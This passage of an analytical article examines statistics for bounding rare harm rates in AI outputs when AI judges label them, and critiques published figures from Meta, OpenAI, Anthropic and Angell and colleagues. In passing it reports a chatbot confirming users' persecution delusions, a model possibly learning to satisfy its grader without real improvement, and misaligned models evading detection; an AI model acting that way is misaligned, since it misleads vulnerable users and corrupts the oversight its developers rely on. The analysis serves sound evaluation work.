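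Kim proposes a "doubly robust" estimator. It predicts each missing expert label from the judge's rating, then corrects the predictions using the outputs that experts reviewed. It stays valid when the predictions are poor, because the company knows each output's chance of review. In a worked example with ρ² = 0.7, 2,000 judge ratings reduce the required human reviews from 200 to 65. But the company must estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and in the invented example, a pilot of 300 outputs would have a 99.7% chance of containing no severe harm.

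| Method | Failure rates tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | 0%, then 5% and above in simulations | Coverage close to 95% |
| Feng and colleagues | Limit of 25% in the main simulation | About 5% of unsafe models pass, as intended |
| Shen and colleagues | 1% to 99% in simulations | Lower error at moderate rates, much higher at 1%; no interval coverage reported |
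| Kim | None; worked examples only | Formulas for the number of reviews |

These tests say little about a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, and the formulas give no reason to expect that the methods would save many reviews there. Feng and colleagues show that knowing the judge's error rates exactly would make their test more powerful, and they call the difference the "Oracle Gap". Closing it would not help much in the example. Shen and colleagues calculate that with known error rates, judge labels divide the variance by

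1 + (judge labels / human labels) × ρ²

With 10 million judge labels and 30,000 expert labels, the variance falls by a factor of 1.27, or about 21%. A billion judge labels would reduce it by a factor of almost 28, but only if the company knew the judge's false-positive rate to within a few false alarms per million outputs.

### Reading more of the flagged outputs

The judge can do more good by helping to choose which outputs experts read. In a random sample, only 1% of reviews go to flagged outputs, although those contain 90% of the harms. If experts review n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged outputs, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

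f² × p(1 − p)/n₁ + (1 − f)² × m(1 − m)/n₀

where p is precision. For a fixed total number of reviews, the variance is lowest when

n₁/n₀ = f√(p(1 − p)) / [(1 − f)√(m(1 − m))]

The number of reviews in each group should therefore be proportional to the group's share of outputs multiplied by the standard deviation of the expert label in that group. In the example, this product is 0.00030 for flagged outputs and 0.00099 for unflagged ones, so about 23% of reviews should go to the flagged 1%. The variance is then about a sixth of what random sampling gives.

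Kim finds that splitting reviews unevenly saves much less, at most 12.9% compared with a uniform review rate. But Kim's formula assumes that expert labels vary equally in every group. In the example, a flagged output is about 890 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so the labels vary far more among the flagged outputs.

With 30,000 reviews, the best split is about 6,950 flagged and 23,050 unflagged outputs. Experts would find about six harms, compared with 0.3 in a random sample, and would usually find all of them among the flagged outputs. The estimate is much better, but the upper bound is worse because each unflagged review now represents more outputs.

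If experts found no harms, the joint bound for both groups would be 1 in 7,800, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a proportional split. More likely, they would find six harms among the flagged outputs and none among the unflagged ones. Bounding each group separately then gives about 1.9 in 100,000 for flagged harms and 15.8 in 100,000 for unflagged ones, so most of the total bound of 1 in 5,600 comes from the unflagged outputs.

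If experts find no harms in 23,050 unflagged reviews, the usual normal approximation treats the missed-harm share as exactly zero, so the upper bound is about 1 in 69,000. But if missed harms actually made up 5 in 100,000 outputs, experts would still find none 31% of the time, and the company would then report a bound of about a quarter of the true rate.

The best split also depends on the missed-harm share, which the company doesn't know. If it cautiously assumes a share of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a split with only 3% of reviews on flagged outputs, which is close to a random sample. Putting more of the reviews on flagged outputs is useful for tracking changes in the harms the judge catches, or for finding examples to study. A company that wants a bound without assuming anything about sensitivity should keep the split proportional.

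### Sampling by risk score

Many judges give a risk score instead of a yes or no. A company can give outputs with higher scores a better chance of review, then weight each reviewed output by the inverse of that chance. If a reviewed output had a 1 in 100 chance of being selected, it counts as 100 outputs. The weighted total is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every output had some chance of review.

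Dobi and colleagues describe a Pinterest system that uses machine learning to guide its sampling and an AI model to label the sample. Weighting corrects for the uneven sampling but not for labelling errors.

It seems natural to review outputs in proportion to their risk, but this does not improve the estimate. Suppose output i has a chance pᵢ of being harmful and a chance πᵢ of review. When harm is rare and experts review only a small share of the N outputs, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately

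(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ/πᵢ

In a random sample of n outputs, πᵢ is n/N, and the formula gives a variance of θ/n. If πᵢ is proportional to pᵢ, every term in the sum is the same, and the variance is again θ/n. Sampling in proportion to risk is therefore no better than random sampling, even when the risk scores are perfectly accurate. The variance is lowest when the chance of review is proportional to the square root of the risk, the rule under which 23% of reviews went to flagged outputs.

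Sampling in proportion to risk also produces very large weights. With the example judge, about 27,000 of 30,000 reviews would go to flagged outputs and 3,000 to unflagged ones. Each reviewed output would represent 3.7 outputs if flagged and 3,300 if unflagged. Experts would find about 24 harms among the flagged outputs, which gives an estimate of about 90 harmful outputs in 10 million. If they also found one harm among the unflagged outputs, the estimate would rise to about 3,400, or 1 in 2,900.

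That would happen only 0.3% of the time in the example. The other 99.7% of the time, the estimate would be based entirely on flagged harms and would typically be slightly too low. The rare large overestimates make the estimate right on average over many surveys, but this doesn't help much if a company runs only one. If the company discarded the unflagged harm as an outlier, it would remove the observation that corrects for the harms the judge misses.

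### Bounds that work with weights

An upper bound for a weighted sample has to allow for a heavily weighted harm that the experts happened not to find. The gamma interval, developed for weighted death rates, does this by adding one imaginary harm with the largest weight when calculating its upper limit, as in the remedy for weighted surveys described earlier. For the sample above, with 24 flagged harms and no unflagged ones, the upper limit is about 1 in 1,000. If experts had also found one unflagged harm, it would be about 1 in 640. Simulations support the gamma interval, but there is no general proof that it is valid.

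Betting-based bounds do have one. The test of a candidate harm rate θ₀ uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each review that the output will be harmless. The odds are fair if the true rate is θ₀, and they favour the house if the true rate is higher. In either case, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the company can reject θ₀ and every higher rate with 95% confidence.

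For an unweighted sample, a gambler who stakes everything on each review multiplies the money by 1/(1 − θ₀) whenever an output is harmless. After n harmless outputs, the gambler has reached $20 if

(1 − θ₀)^n ≤ 0.05

The bound is therefore the same as the rule of three. With weights, each harm costs the gambler an amount proportional to its weight, so the stake must be small enough that the most heavily weighted harm cannot cost more than the gambler has. The smaller stake makes the winnings grow more slowly, and after a clean sample the bound is three times the largest weight divided by the total number of outputs. In the risk-proportional sample, that is also about 1 in 1,000.

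The gambler can lose everything by betting the maximum when the next review finds a harm with the largest weight, so a cautious company would bet less. If it bet 80% of the maximum in an unweighted sample, it would need about 37,400 clean reviews to support a bound of 1 in 10,000, or about 57,600 reviews if experts found one harm. The fixed plans described earlier required 30,000 and 47,400. In return, the company can check the results after every review and decide whether to continue, which would invalidate a fixed plan, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the next label.

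Neither method makes the weighted sample as useful as a random one for bounding the harm rate. After 30,000 reviews, a clean random sample gives a bound ten times lower than the risk-proportional sample does.

### A second judge for the flags

A company can also send every flagged output to a second AI judge and have experts read only the outputs that both judges flag. Suppose the second judge recognises 90% of the harms the first one flagged and clears 99% of the false alarms. In the example, this leaves 81 of the 90 harms and about 1,000 of the 99,999 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, and experts can read all 1,081 remaining flags.

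Adding a second judge works very well if the company has good evidence about the two judges' combined sensitivity. Suppose both judges flag the same 81 of 100 planted cases, and natural harms are equally easy to catch. After experts read the 1,081 flags the judges share and find 81 natural harms, the upper bound is about 1 in 71,000. Reading all 100,089 flags from the first judge gave almost the same bound, 1 in 74,000, so the second judge saves about 99,000 reviews.

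The second judge also lowers the upper bound the company can claim before experts read anything. Dividing the remaining flags by the judges' combined sensitivity of 81% gives at most 1,335 harmful outputs, or 1 in 7,500. With the first judge alone, the upper bound was 1 in 90.

The benefit depends on how many false alarms the second judge clears:

| Share of false alarms cleared | Flags left for experts | Ceiling before expert review |
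|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,081 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 90% | 10,081 | 1 in 800 |
| 50% | 50,081 | 1 in 160 |

Two judges built on similar models may raise the same false alarms, so the second may clear far fewer of them than its specificity on ordinary outputs suggests. Running the same judge again, as MagicSchool did, removes random errors but not mistakes the judge makes every time. A second judge is more likely to help if it uses a different model or has instructions written for the first judge's typical false alarms.

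Sensitivity is harder to check. The second judge will wrongly clear some real harms, nine in the example, in addition to the ten that the first judge missed. The company should measure the combined sensitivity by running planted cases through both judges in sequence. Multiplying their separate sensitivities would overstate it if the second judge does worse on the harms that reach it than on harms in general.

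Without evidence about sensitivity, adding a second judge barely reduces the number of outputs experts must review. The second judge checks only the outputs that the first judge flagged, so harm could remain both in the outputs the first judge left unflagged and in those the second judge cleared. Only about 0.01% of outputs remain flagged after both checks, so experts would still have to read about 29,997 of the others to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000.

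## What do published figures on rare harms support?

The company in the invented example can look up how many outputs its experts read and how its judge performed on planted cases. Outsiders know only what a company publishes, which often leaves out the judge's error rates. Published figures may also count something other than severely harmful outputs, such as views of banned posts or signs of distress in users' messages.

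### When people label the sample

Meta estimates what share of views on Facebook and Instagram go to content that breaks its rules. It samples views, and people label the content in each. For common violations, it publishes a 95% range. For some rare violations, reviewers find too few cases to calculate a range, so Meta publishes only a 95% upper limit. Meta's example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or 4 views in 10,000.

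If Meta drew views at random and found no violations, it would need about 7,500 of them to support a limit of 0.04%. One violation in that sample would raise the limit to 0.063%, and two would raise it to 0.084%. Jumps of this size fit Meta's warning that its limits may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change. (For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where they are likelier, so its own calculation will differ.)

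The 0.04% limit covers only the parts of the two services that Meta samples, which account for more than 90% of views and exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Without further assumptions, it does not limit the rate in the unsampled parts, so a limit for all views could be as high as 10%.

Meta acknowledges that reviewers also make mistakes. It may have two people label a view, with a third to break ties. Suppose each reviewer wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless views as violations. If their mistakes are independent, this procedure reduces the false-positive rate to about 3 in a million. If each reviewer recognises 80% of real violations, the procedure recognises 90%, and correcting for the missed violations raises a limit of 0.04% to 0.045%. Meta's published explanation does not give the reviewers' actual error rates.

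A change in labelling can shift a measured rate by more than sampling error does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity at 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. The two 95% ranges do not overlap, because they account for sampling error but not for a change in the reviewers' standards. Either the earlier reviewers missed about a third of what the later ones found, or the later ones raised more false alarms. The midpoints differ by 0.035 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the whole 0.04% limit.

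In the same announcement, Meta said that it was starting to use AI to help measure violations and that its next reports would reflect this. An AI judge would need an extremely low false-positive rate to support limits as low as 0.04%. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025, which is a low error rate for moderation. But a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag more than twice as many views as a 0.04% limit allows, even if none were violations, so people would still have to check its flags.

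AI could also make violations look rarer than they are. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the share of Facebook views that went to nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The report's overview does not explain who or what labelled the samples. If similar models both removed violations and labelled the samples, they would probably miss the same violations, and the measured rate would fall further than the true rate.

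Meta also reports an "enforcement precision" of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, as a measure of wrongful enforcement. Like reviews of flagged outputs, these figures can't show how much violating content Meta missed.

### Signs of distress in users' messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures measure how often users show signs of distress, and ChatGPT may have responded well in most of these cases.

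OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It adds in a footnote that detecting a useful share of the real cases requires tolerating some false positives, as in tests for rare diseases. In the announcement, OpenAI does not give its system's precision or sensitivity, or say whether the published rates are raw flag rates or corrected ones.

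If 0.01% is a raw flag rate, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.01%. But a false-positive rate of 0.01% would be enough to produce every flag, so the true rate could be zero. Dividing the flag rate by the system's sensitivity gives an upper limit on the true rate of 1 message in 9,000 if the system detects 90% of cases, 1 in 5,000 if it detects half, and 1 in 1,000 if it detects a tenth.

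If half the flags are correct and the system also detects half the real cases, the number of false alarms equals the number of missed cases, so the published rate is right. An outsider can't tell whether this has happened.

The choice between counting users and counting messages matters here too. Suppose the average user sends 20 messages a week. If every flagged message came from a different user, 0.01% of messages would correspond to 0.2% of users. The published figure is 0.07%, which would mean about three flagged messages per flagged user. We would expect such clusters from people in a crisis, but false alarms could also cluster, for example if a novelist spent the week drafting a story about psychosis.

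A reader can't work out the rate of harmful replies from these figures. OpenAI also tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, and an automated evaluation judged 92% of the responses fully compliant with the company's guidelines. Multiplying the remaining 8% by the 0.01% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania would suggest that 1 message in 125,000 both shows these signs and gets a poor reply. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A reply can also fall short of the guidelines without being severely harmful.

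A more cautious calculation assumes that every reply to a user with these signs might be harmful. If OpenAI's system detects at least half of the real cases, harmful replies to these users make up at most 1 in 5,000 messages. This bound covers only one kind of harm, and no published evidence supports the assumption that the system detects at least half of the cases.

OpenAI also estimates that the update reduced non-compliant responses to difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in real traffic. Judge errors can make a relative reduction look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the true failure rate fell by 80%, from 10% to 2%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate would measure a fall from 11.7% to 4.7%, or about 60%, because most of the remaining flags would be false alarms. The reduction could also be overstated, because OpenAI uses the same guidelines to train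 the model and to track its performance. The model may have learned to produce responses that the judge passes without improving as much as the figures suggest.

The announcement does include one measure of human disagreement. When mental-health clinicians rated whether responses were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and equally common in both directions, each clinician would be wrong about 13% to 18% of the time, which is far too often for a review of 30,000 outputs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since professionals may reasonably differ on these hard cases and most random outputs would be easy to judge. The agreement figure also concerns the quality of ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show how accurately OpenAI detects distress.

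### A severe rating for 1 conversation in 1,300

Anthropic has published much more about its method. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1,499,397 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make poor value judgments or act against their values. The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", which includes confirming a user's delusions or providing fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

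This figure measures potential harm, not whether the user came to believe anything false. A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, which left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential harm in each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion. If we account only for sampling error, the 95% interval for the rate is narrow, from 0.072% to 0.080%. But those 1,140 are only 1.03% of the conversations that passed the screen. If Opus wrongly rated 1.03% of the conversations that passed as severe, the true rate could be zero. That would be a false-positive rate of only 0.076% across all the conversations.

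| Share of screened conversations wrongly rated severe | False alarms | Correct severe ratings | Rate after removing false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,140 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 110 | 1,030 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.5% | 551 | 589 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1.0% | 1,102 | 38 | 1 in 39,000 |

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with those of one human labeler, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus matched the human exactly on 74% of them and came within one level on 96%. These are averages over all seven scales and all four levels, and the paper does not report how often Opus wrongly gave a severe rating.

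Agreement within one level is especially weak evidence here, because it counts rating a moderate conversation as severe as a success. Opus rated about 7,200 conversations as moderate or severe for reality distortion. If none of them were truly severe, rating 16% of them one level too high would account for the whole published figure. In the validation, 22% of Opus's ratings were exactly one level away from the human's. Some of those were presumably too low, so this does not show that the severe ratings were wrong, but rating 16% of conversations one level too high would not have looked unusual.

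The validation sample was also too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 1.03%. Only 50 of the 350 ratings concerned reality distortion. Even if the human had rated none of those 50 conversations severe and Opus had agreed every time, Opus's false-positive rate could still have been as high as 5.8%. Ruling out 1.03% would take about 290 screened conversations that a person had confirmed were not severe, with no false alarms among them.

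Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and caution against treating the results as high-precision estimates. They suggest that the first screen may reduce false positives, but they did not measure this. They also defend related classifiers that look for signs that a user's beliefs or actions had actually become distorted. They find even a few real examples reassuring, because a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many spurious ones in the same search.

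This argument could work if someone had checked a random sample of the classifier's detections. If five out of five were real, precision would be at least 55% with 95% confidence. But the team had adjusted the classifiers' instructions until the results matched their own judgement on these examples, so the examples were not an independent test. They also came from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Problems may be more common in those conversations than in ordinary traffic, which would make precision higher in them as well.

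There is other evidence that the severe ratings are not all false alarms. According to the AI-written summaries, Claude told users that their fears of persecution were "CONFIRMED", often over dozens of exchanges. The rate of moderate or severe problems was also about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in those about software development. Mistakes alone could not explain that difference if the judge made them equally often on every topic. But the judge may make more mistakes when people discuss their relationships, and Sharma and colleagues found that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. I think the true rate of severe problems is very unlikely to be zero, but the published data don't show whether it is closer to 1 in 1,500 or 1 in 15,000.

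The true rate can be higher than the published one because of missed cases, but not because of false alarms. According to the paper's abstract, severe problems occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. For reality distortion, after allowing for chance, this holds only if the screening model and Opus together catch at least 80% of severe cases. In a separate test, the screen kept 88% of conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three main problems. If it keeps the same share of severe cases, Opus must recognise at least 90% of those that reach it.

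| Severe cases that Opus recognises, if the screen keeps 88% | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 550 |
| 25% | 1 in 280 |

The 88% is uncertain. The test treated Opus's ratings as correct, so it could not detect problems that both models missed. It also used the conversations with user feedback, of which the screen kept about 22%, compared with 7% in the main study, so the screen may behave differently on ordinary traffic. The screen also removes conversations in which the user has malicious intent, which makes the study unsuitable for estimating how often Claude helps people build weapons.

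The most efficient check on false alarms would be to have people read some of the 1,140 conversations rated severe. If they read 100 at random and agreed with 60 of the ratings, precision would be at least 51%, and the rate of severe conversations would be at least about 1 in 2,600. Anthropic's privacy rules kept people from reading the conversations in the main study, but the human labeler could read some of the feedback conversations, so the same check was possible there. It would have been a better use of the labeler's time than measuring average agreement, at least for supporting this figure.

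Sharma and colleagues also applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 feedback conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and the share with moderate or severe problems rose. Judge error affects a trend less than a single rate, because a constant number of false alarms cannot produce an increase. The rate also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift between topics does not fully explain the increase. But if users had started to confide more in Claude, the judge might have both found more real problems and raised more false alarms.

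### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The study by Angell and colleagues, described earlier, does count harmful outputs. For each model, an AI judge labelled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a model that always refuses has a 63% chance of appearing to give at least one harmful answer to any given request.

The next table shows the false-positive rate that would produce each model's result if all its answers were harmless and the judge's mistakes were independent and equally common on every request:

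| Model | Requests with at least one answer judged harmful | False-positive rate that would explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

Any of these rates would be hard to rule out with an ordinary calibration set. A judge would have to review about 22,000 confirmed harmless answers without a false alarm to show that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 7,400.

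Comparing the models provides a check on false alarms that needs no calibration set, because the same judge scored all five. If the judge had the same false-positive rate on every model, that rate could not be much above 1 in 51,000, or Olmo's result would have been higher. False alarms would then affect at most about 18% of requests for any model, and Llama-3.1-8B would still have given a truly harmful answer to at least 68% of requests. This reasoning fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's refusals than on another's, for example because one model repeats the harmful request before declining it.

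Experts could settle the matter by reading the flagged answers. Reading one for each request with a flag would take about 230 reviews for Llama-3.1-8B and about 880 for all five models. If the first flagged answer to a request was harmless, they would have to read others to the same request.

Because 10,000 answers per request are expensive, Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper way to estimate the rate. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample x₁ to x_k from the unsafe version and weight each answer by how much likelier the original model was to produce it:

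estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p and q are the probabilities of the answer under the original and unsafe models, and h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This method, called importance sampling, can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and its estimates generally matched the results from 10,000 ordinary samples.

However, the formula uses the judge's labels, so on average it gives the judge's flag rate for a request, including false alarms. Comparing it with ordinary sampling can't reveal this problem, because both methods used the same judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could behave harmfully without being detected.

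Importance sampling can also hide the judge's false alarms. Suppose the original model almost always refuses, the unsafe version still refuses 10% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 refusals. Each refusal sampled from the unsafe version then has a weight of about 10. In 99% of runs with 1,000 answers, the judge would wrongly flag no refusals. In the other 1%, a single false alarm would add one percentage point to the estimate. Most runs can therefore give an estimate far below the judge's false-positive rate, so a low estimate doesn't show that the judge is that accurate.

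Some published estimates are extremely low, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Ordinary sampling cannot confirm a rate that low, since 10,000 answers with no flags rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,300. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no flagged answers from their main comparison of the two methods. The lowest estimates are thus useful for ranking requests, but they don't support an upper bound of a few in a trillion.

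A rate that is accurate for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For the most harmful rewording of the request about gender, Phi-4's estimated rate rose to 1.5 in 1,000. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Each of these increased rates is the highest of 25 estimates, so chance may have inflated them somewhat, but further ordinary sampling agreed with them.

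Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to forecast how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the team appears to have divided the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests would have had versions in both groups. Forecasting from written prompts to real traffic is much harder, because users may ask for kinds of harm that none of the prompts covered.
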